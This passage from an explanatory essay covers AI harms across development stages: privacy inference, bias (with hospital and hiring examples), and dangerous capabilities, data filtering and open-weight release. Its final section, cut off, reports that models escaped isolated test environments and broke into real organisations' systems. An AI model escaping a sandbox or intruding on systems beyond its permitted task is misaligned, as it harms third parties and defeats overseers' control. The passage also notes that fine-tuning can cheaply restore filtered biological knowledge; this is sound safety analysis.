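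The researchers didn't know the users' real attributes, so they counted an answer as right if it agreed with human annotators. The result therefore shows that the model can match careful people on comments that contain clues. The bigger change was in cost, since the model was about 100 times cheaper than the annotators. People could always study a stranger's old comments, but now anyone can do this to thousands of strangers. In a follow-up from the same research group, Yukhymenko and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with 18 models on invented comments, which supports the result but isn't an independent replication.

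The EDPB's test for anonymity does not cover this harm, because both of its conditions concern people whose data the developer used for training. A model could meet both and still infer the income of someone who was never in the dataset. No change to the training data would protect that person either, unless it made the model worse at understanding language. Deployment is the more promising place to act, because a company can refuse requests to profile people at that stage. EU law already treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, and California's privacy law expressly includes inferences that a business draws to create a consumer profile.

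#### False statements

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, but chatbots sometimes produce false statements about real people. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given incorrect information about noyb's founder, Max Schrems. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that OpenAI neither corrected the information nor said what data it was processing about him, and treats the complaint as a sign that data protection authorities already regulate AI. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also included true details, such as his home town.

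An invented murder probably has no counterpart in the training data, so there is no source to correct and the harm is hard to place. It comes partly from training, which rewards plausible text, and partly from the decision to deploy a system that answers questions about private individuals. Correcting one bad answer does little, because the model may produce a different story the next time someone asks. A company can block all answers about the person, but that also removes true information and can affect others with the same name. It can also have the system retrieve a reliable source, which helps public figures much more than people nobody has written about. Some victims might prefer to sue for defamation, which raises the separate question of who is liable.

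#### Secrets typed into chatbots

People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. This information enters the pipeline at deployment, after training, and companies usually store it in ordinary logs. It is easier to deal with than information in the weights because the company can find and delete a user's conversations. The EDPB treats these logs as personal data even if the model is anonymous.

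The risk grows if the company later trains on the conversations, because a secret can end up in the weights and come out in an answer to someone else. The EDPB says regulators should consider whether the company uses what people type only to personalize their own service or to improve the service for all its customers, since users may expect the first but not the second. A user can also type in another person's secret, such as a friend's diagnosis. The friend has no account and no settings to change, and probably never learns that the company has the information.

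### One home address

Suppose a woman moves to a new town to escape a violent former partner. She joins a gardening club that lists its members' addresses on one public web page. A developer scrapes the page and trains a model on it, the model memorizes her address, and a chatbot using that model gives it to the former partner when he asks where she lives.

In the EU, the address is personal data even though it was public, so the developer needed a legal basis for collecting it. The EDPB suggests leaving out publications that could expose people to physical harm, but a filter for such publications would not flag a gardening club's page. To exclude the address, the developer would have to remove all private addresses, which would have very little effect on the model's abilities.

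In California the answer depends on how the address got onto the page. The state's privacy law doesn't protect "publicly available" information, which includes information that people made public themselves or gave to someone else without restricting who could see it. If the woman never told the club to keep her address private, it may not count as personal information, in which case AB 1008 wouldn't protect her. The original bill would have helped her by excluding scraped data from this exemption. Industry groups objected that information doesn't stop being public because of how someone collects it, and the bill's author dropped the clause.

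The club made the address public, and the former partner could have found the page with a search engine or a chatbot that retrieves web pages. If the club takes the page down, neither will find it, but a model that memorized the address will still contain it.

A model is unlikely to memorize something from a single page, but it can happen. Some of the text that researchers extracted from GPT-2 came from only one document. The former partner also doesn't need the training data to recognize the right answer. If the model gives the true address 5% of the time and otherwise invents a new one, then in 100 tries he will see the true address about five times and most of the others once. He might also visit the addresses, which would put strangers at risk too.

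On Hamburg's view, the woman can demand that the company running the chatbot stop giving out her address, but she has no claim about the model. With closed weights, that may well protect her, because every request passes through one developer's servers. If the weights are open, she would have to find every company that uses them, and the former partner could run the model at home without any filter. On the EDPB's view, the model isn't anonymous, because an ordinary question is enough to get her address. She could then ask the developer to erase it from the weights. If the weights are open, though, copies people had already downloaded would still contain it even if the developer managed to erase it, so the developer's last good chance to protect her is before the release.

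## Bias from data, from design choices and from use

Here, an AI system is biased if it gives some group of people systematically worse results for no good reason. The group may miss out on interviews or medical care, for example, or the system may repeat a stereotype about them. Copyright and privacy complaints usually concern a particular book or address, which a researcher can look for in a model. Bias shows up only as a pattern across many decisions, so a rejected applicant who suspects it cannot point to anything specific as evidence.

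Similar patterns of harm can have different causes. The computer scientists Suresh and Guttag listed six sources of harm in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). The published version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), added a seventh, learning bias. It includes a hypothetical example of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. Adding records of women who had heart attacks improves it. The other trains a model on résumés that people have rated, and it underrates women. Adding more women's résumés doesn't help, because the raters were unfair to women and the new résumés have the same kind of rating.

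### Seven sources

| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflects an unequal world | Models trained on news and web text link "nurse" with women | Decide what the model should reflect, and sample the data unevenly on purpose |
| Representation bias | The data has too few examples of some people | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a large image dataset, came from the US, and a model trained on it was worse at recognizing bridegrooms in Pakistan and India | Collect more data on the missing group |
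| Measurement bias | The label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, and poorer for some groups | Crime prediction tools count arrests, and police patrol minority areas more heavily | Measure something else, or measure it better |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that differ | Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, vary between ethnic groups | Let the model treat the groups differently |
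| Learning bias | Training choices make the model worse on rare cases | Shrinking a model to save memory can hurt accuracy mostly on small groups | Change the training goal or method |
| Evaluation bias | The test data leaves some people out | Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so tests missed how badly commercial tools did on them | Balance the test data and report results for each group |
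| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it wasn't built for | Courts used scores that predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences | Change how people use the output |

Suresh and Guttag left out a table of remedies because they didn't want to suggest that a standard set of fixes exists. The last column simplifies their discussion.

The sources of bias don't correspond exactly to the five stages of the pipeline. Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. Evaluation bias lets a developer release a bad model without noticing, though it doesn't make the model worse.

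The paper explains the two colleagues' different results by describing the pipeline as a chain of functions. A sampling function $s$ determines which people end up in the data. A measurement function $t$ turns the thing the developer cares about, $Y$, into the label in the data, $Y' = t(Y)$, which the model learns to predict. In the heart attack case the fault was in $s$, so more records fixed it. In the hiring case the fault was in $t$, because the ratings stood in for ability. Collecting more résumés changes $s$ but not $t$.

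### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known real case of a bad label comes from American hospitals. They run programs that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, many use an algorithm to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients.

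The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% for the program. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. When the researchers simulated a program in which Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick, the Black share of the patients automatically considered rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

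The algorithm's developer had trained it to predict each patient's cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had worse access to care and received less of it. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but it did use past insurance claims, which reflect how much care people have received.

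A simplified example shows why rebalancing the data would not have helped. Suppose care costs $1,000 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $800 for Black patients, and the program admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. A white patient needs four conditions to get in, and a Black patient needs five. If the developer doubles the number of Black patients in the data, the model learns the $800 figure more precisely, but a Black patient still needs five conditions.

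*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the hospital case, shows that when a label is a biased stand-in for the outcome a developer wants to predict, extra inputs can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting that outcome.

Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients to predict different quantities. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers acknowledged a limit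 of their study, which covered one algorithm at one medical center. But the mechanism could affect any hospital that uses cost to measure need.

Suresh and Guttag place this mistake, a bad label, in the stage where developers generate data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* places it earlier, in the definition and design of the model, before anyone collects data. The checklist's placement seems more useful, because someone auditing the hospital's data would find accurate bills and enough patients of each race. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to ask what the developer was trying to predict.

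Hospitals can compare possible labels on a small sample of patients before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method for doing this and tests it on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

### Is bias a data problem?

In June 2020, Twitter users noticed that PULSE, a research tool that turns blurry photos of faces into sharp ones, had turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that AI systems are biased when their data is biased. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." (ML is machine learning.)

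LeCun's argument went roughly like this:

1. A model gets its behavior from its training data.
2. PULSE relied on a model trained mostly on white faces.
3. If the developers had trained exactly the same system on faces from Senegal, it would have made everyone look African.
4. So the bias came from the data and not from the method.

The second premise is true and the third is probably true. But the third is a but-for test, so it shows only that the data was one necessary condition. A different method might also have prevented the error, and the conclusion excludes that possibility without support.

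In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that design choices, as well as data, determine who bears a model's errors. Developers can't make their data perfectly balanced, because they don't know every group that matters and rarely have labels for them. When data is unbalanced, choices such as how far to compress a model can greatly change its errors on small groups while barely affecting its average accuracy. Suresh and Guttag cite two examples. Compressed models keep what they learned about common cases and lose rarer ones. Training methods that stop a model from revealing personal data can also cause bias, because they weaken the influence of unusual examples and the model does worse on them.

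A defender of LeCun could reply that these design choices cause harm only because some groups are rare in the data. Suresh and Guttag partly agree, saying that more balanced data can help prevent learning bias. In such cases the harm requires both the data and the design, just as the harm to the sick child required both the old web pages and the missing pharmacist. Hooker's practical point still holds, because a developer can usually change a training method more easily than find millions of missing examples.

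The hospital algorithm is a harder case for LeCun's side because it had plenty of accurate data. If the label counts as part of the data, this was a data problem too, but "biased data" then covers almost every decision the developer made and no longer helps identify what to fix. Suresh and Guttag similarly argue that LeCun's tweet treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it.

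Better data also can't fix a harm that comes from how people use a system. A court that sets sentences using a score designed for another purpose could do harm even if the score were equally accurate for everyone. LeCun did consider use to some extent, since he also wrote that bias matters far more in a deployed product than in an academic paper.

### Does fixing the base model help later users?

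In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether correcting bias in a base model also corrects it in the systems that other companies build on that model. They altered a pretrained language model to change how strongly it linked identities with stereotypes, then fine-tuned it for two tasks, guessing people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments. They measured how much worse the finished systems performed for some groups, such as women in certain occupations.

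Reducing bias in the base model made little difference to disparities in the finished systems. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained those disparities better. But the base model still mattered, because simple changes to how often identities appeared in the fine-tuning data didn't work when the model had been pretrained.

This suggests that the vendor of the hiring tool shouldn't count on the developer's work to make the tool fair, and should look at its 50,000 old résumés first. But the result may not apply to companies that skip fine-tuning. Many now give a general chatbot a job description, some résumés and a written instruction to rank them, so no second dataset overrides what the model learned upstream.

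Studies of language models that screen résumés have found bias in opposite directions. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, put different names on real résumés and had three models match them to job descriptions. The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that newer chatbots favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

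The newer study also shows how deployment can bring out a bias that simpler tests miss. The chatbots showed little bias when given a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, but bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Training is probably part of the cause, since every model they tested leaned the same way. Stronger instructions in the prompt didn't reliably fix the problem. The researchers usually cut the gap to below 1% by finding the directions inside the models that correspond to race and gender and neutralizing them while the models ran. A vendor that builds on a closed model would have to ask the developer to do this.

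### How the cut-off changes the result

A common way to measure bias in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. That selects 50 people from A and 30 from B, so the ratio is

$$\frac{30/100}{50/100} = 0.6$$

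The four-fifths rule, in US federal guidelines from 1978, compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish these ratios.

If the employer moves the cut-off, the ratio changes even though the model and every applicant's score stay the same. One possible set of scores would give these results:

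| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Total interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 13 |
| 70 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 60 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 148 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 0.98 | 188 |

With a cut-off of 60, the employer passes the four-fifths rule but has to hold 148 interviews. An employer with time for only 13 interviews would get an impact ratio of 0.30 from the same tool. A vendor therefore can't truthfully promise a certain impact ratio, because the ratio depends partly on the cut-off the customer uses.

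The measure also depends on what one counts. At a cut-off of 70, the tool rejects 70 people from B and 50 from A, so people in B are 1.4 times as likely to get a rejection. At 60 it rejects 32 and 20, which is 1.6 times. Lowering the cut-off improves the ratio of selections and worsens the ratio of rejections. (The gap in percentage points falls from 20 to 12, so the lower cut-off does seem fairer overall.)

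Sample size matters too. If the employer had selected 5 of 10 applicants from A and 3 of 10 from B, the ratio would also be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference is almost three standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

The employer can lower the cut-off for everybody but not just for group B, because since 1991 the federal Civil Rights Act has barred employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes. An employer that wants to be fair but can't hold more interviews therefore needs a better model or another way to choose people.

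### Why the law can ignore the stage, then needs it

Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable even if nobody meant to discriminate. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, this liability arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Lawyers call this disparate impact.

Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that a disparate impact case has traditionally had three steps. First, the applicant shows that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

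In the first step, the applicant doesn't have to say where in the pipeline the bias came from, because the "practice" can be the use of the tool. The statute also lets an applicant treat a whole selection process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This rule suits a model trained on both web pages and old résumés. If the employer can't justify the tool in the second step, the applicant wins even if no one has examined the training data. This is a big advantage for an applicant who has seen only a rejection email.

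The stage matters again at the third step, because an alternative has to be something specific, such as a lower cut-off, a different label, more data on women, or a different training method. Each of these belongs to a stage, and the vendor or developer has the evidence for most of them. In the hospital case, researchers had the patients' records and could train new models, so they could show that a model predicting chronic conditions would pick different patients. A job applicant usually can't do that.

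The choice of alternative also affects who has to act. The employer can change the cut-off in an afternoon, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Hooker's findings help applicants because they suggest that models with nearly the same average accuracy can treat small groups very differently. So an employer can't assume that reducing its tool's disparity would make the tool less accurate.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

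The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact theory. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the office says the proper use of disparate impact is "to smoke out intentional discrimination."

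Knappenberger reports three changes that the office wants, and each would make a case against a hiring tool harder:

- The employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Almost any tool that sorts applicants faster than a person would pass.
- The applicant would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not other practices or outside factors. An employer could then blame historical bias, which by definition comes from outside.
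- An alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

The second change would require applicants to separate the possible causes at the start of a case, when they have the least information. The emphasis on intent also fits AI badly. The hospital algorithm's developer probably never meant to harm Black patients, so a search for intent would have found none.

The opinion isn't a court ruling and doesn't change the statute. Epstein Becker Green notes that it binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Applicants can still sue, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor of hiring software, but increasingly without the agency's help. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two nearly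 40-year-old documents on June 30. The agency has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). It also voted to propose ending the reports that employers file on the makeup of their workforce (Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Without such records, outcome-based claims are harder to build, even if the law allows them.

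### Colorado and the EU

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and deployers to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including through risk management and impact assessments, but it never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the state's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026, and it applies to decisions from January 1, 2027.

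The new law requires disclosure where the old one required prevention. It covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The developer must tell the deployer the system's purpose, the categories of data used to train it (as far as the developer knows) and its known limits. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role and how to request more information, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data it used.

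This is a real gain for applicants like the one in the hiring example, who often didn't know that software was involved. The applicant could also correct wrong facts, such as an employment date, and ask for a review by a person who can overrule the result. But the law excludes predictions and scores from the right to correction, so the applicant couldn't challenge the score of 61 directly. The deployer also has to offer human review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

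If an applicant sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new act requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the developer 70% at fault for training on biased résumés and the employer 30% at fault for its rule of interviewing only the top 20, the developer would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The developer would owe nothing if the employer had used the tool in a way the developer never intended, documented or advertised. A contract can't shift one company's share to the other, with an exception for developers whose customers misused their tools.

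So the applicant can prove discrimination from the outcome, but to settle who pays, the companies then have to argue about which stage caused it. That division seems sensible, since the companies hold the records. Enforcement of the disclosure duties may start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have only an informal promise that the attorney general's office will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations."

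Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and for hiring tools they now begin on December 2, 2027.

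The hospital algorithm would have passed a rule requiring representative data, because its data was representative. But Article 10 also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. A developer that took this seriously would have to record that it was using cost to measure need, and a regulator could then ask why. The duty still applies at only one stage, so an employer's cut-off can produce a ratio of 0.30 even when the data meets every requirement.

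## Dangerous capabilities in training data, released weights and use

Complaints about copyright, privacy and bias usually start with someone who has already been harmed. The dangerous-capability harms that worry people most, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help, haven't happened. Nobody can trace them back to a stage of the pipeline, so people have to decide in advance where the danger lies.

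A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute substantially to severe harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. Harm also requires a tendency and an opportunity. A model's tendency is how it uses the ability, for example whether it refuses to help an attacker or attacks something without being asked. The opportunity is everything else the harm needs, such as an internet connection, a laboratory, or a user with bad intentions.

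Capability, tendency and opportunity can change separately. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests to break into networks, the model's tendency changes but its capability stays much the same. If the developer disconnects it from the internet, only the opportunity changes. Data and initial training mostly determine capability, later training mostly determines tendency, and release and deployment mostly determine opportunity. So people who disagree about which of the three matters most will often disagree about which stage to regulate.

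### Is the danger in the model or in its use?

Many developers and lawmakers treat danger as a property of the model. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some abilities could cause mass harm in the wrong hands.
2. A model has or lacks these abilities before anyone deploys it.
3. If somebody publishes or steals the weights, nobody can take them back.
4. So the time to act is before release, and the thing to examine is the model.

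Several kinds of rules rest on this argument. A compute threshold places duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes what developers wrote in 2025 as they approached such levels. Anthropic, for example, turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic science training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Other rules would limit who may publish weights.

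The third premise is the strongest, because no one can control a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The weakest is the unstated premise that someone can tell which models are dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the tasks weren't hard enough. METR had to rely partly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

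Compute is easier to measure, but it can miss small, specialized models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that learn from the sequences of proteins as a chatbot learns from text. The largest had three billion weights and trained on 315 billion tokens. A standard estimate is six operations per weight per token, so training took about

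$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11}) \approx 5.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. The EU's threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models is $10^{25}$, about 1,800 times higher. Yet Maiwald and colleagues warn that people could misuse models of this type to help design new pathogens, and developers usually release them with open weights.

The opposite position is that safety depends on how people use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, also use phishing emails as an example. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model can't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. They make the same argument about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions are about general laboratory work. They conclude that most defenses should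 be placed where attackers use the outputs, for example in scanners that check incoming email.

Their strongest premise is that the model often lacks the information it needs to tell a good use from a bad one. Better training wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can leave the information out. Their weakest premise is that defenses elsewhere can be enough. An email scanner that misses one phishing message in a hundred is still very useful, but a defense that misses one engineered pandemic in a hundred might not be good enough.

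They accept a few exceptions, such as AI-made sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults too, but withdrew that example because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it's reasonable for developers to block all nudity, since society loses much less from that than from a ban on writing emails. So even on their view, a blunt fix to the model is sometimes justified. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, similarly argues that some measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

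Whether it is better to act on the model or on its use therefore depends on the harm. One factor is whether a developer can remove the dangerous ability without removing useful ones.

### Leaving knowledge out of the data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They first searched the training documents for terms that often appear in writing about biological threats. Their strongest filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. They then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

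The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. On subjects unrelated to biology, they did about as well as a model trained on everything. This is some evidence against the claim that a model must do without bioengineering altogether to be safe, though a multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge, not the ability to help someone in a laboratory.

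The harder test was whether someone could put the filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. Developers usually add safeguards after training, and attackers can typically undo these with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not much in absolute terms, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computer time.

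O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, because the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That seems plausible for expert knowledge that few people write down, but less so for proteins, because the sequences of many viral proteins are in public databases.

The protein study supports this. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one AI chip and cost $47 to $79. By the estimate above, the fine-tuning used less than 0.5% of the computing power used in the original training.

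On the protein study's mutation test, retroviruses were the only virus family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had any effect on the largest model, and several other families showed almost none. A developer that reported only the average drop in performance on viral proteins would therefore give a misleading picture of its safeguards.

Filters seem to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens about medicine, rather than whole documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Maiwald and colleagues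 also found larger effects in larger models. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it's unclear how far the trend continues.

#### Where filtering fails

Filtering training data doesn't help much if someone gives the model the missing information when they use it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the relevant summary. A retrieval system could supply the same kind of documents automatically. Disrupting the models' internal processing of dangerous topics made it harder for them to use the summaries, but none of the defenses the researchers tested worked against an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

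They reply that if a model can find a dangerous document by searching, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. That holds for finding a document, but much less for understanding it. A novice may be able to download a virology paper but not follow it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while being rude doesn't require precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviors.

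Filtering is harder for computer hacking, because attackers and defenders need mostly the same skills to find a weakness in a program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this overlap as an open question for filtering, along with whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data. If a good programmer can work out how to break into a system, a model trained on enough ordinary code might too, and a filter would then have no particular data to remove.

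### Releasing the weights

If a filter turns out not to work, a developer with closed weights can fix it on its own servers that day. The developer can also monitor for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring is much easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, hacking and biological misuse. A company can't count the operations it missed, so such reports don't show how well monitoring works overall.

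With open weights, all of this is impossible once the file is public. That is an argument for caution, but it doesn't show that releasing a particular model makes anyone less safe. In 2024 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools, given existing defenses:

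$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm with the release}) - P(\text{harm without it})$$

As Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the results, the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding weaknesses in software but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent.

The idea is useful because it stops people from blaming a model for something anyone could already do. The first of its two problems is that the answer goes out of date. The finding about software described the open models of early 2024, and by 2026 closed models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so keeping weights closed mostly delays the spread of these capabilities. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it, for example to find and repair weaknesses that the next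 open model could exploit.

The second problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of some serious attack is 1%, and each new open model adds 0.2 percentage points. Each developer could truthfully say that its release adds very little, yet after ten releases the chance is 3%. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with a fixed starting point, but would then blame the last developer for risk that the other nine added.

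### What novices managed in a laboratory

The probabilities in that formula are usually guesses, but in biology a large randomized trial has measured part of what AI adds. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of the time, with the filters for dangerous topics switched off.

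Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out an effect of AI. The researchers had expected 19% of the people without AI to succeed. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them grew cells (69% compared with 55% of those without AI).

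The researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of finishing the main sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 out of 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, about 87 would succeed with it, with a plausible range from 45 to 155. How much 21 extra successes per 1,000 would matter depends on what the novices are making.

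The trial supports the position that safety depends on use, because it is good evidence that knowledge alone doesn't get a novice very far. But it tested the chatbots of mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. It also left out steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. And it didn't test how much AI helps trained people, who may be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and asking the right questions.

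Records of actual harm are consistent with the trial. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied reports from the AI Incident Database and found that so far the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. This is a good reason not to exempt weak systems from regulation. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a database of past incidents can't contain a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet.

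### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026 several models did serious harm when nobody was trying to misuse them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems.

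All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The exercise gave the model a fictional target and told it to find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents that Anthropic analyzed in depth went differently:

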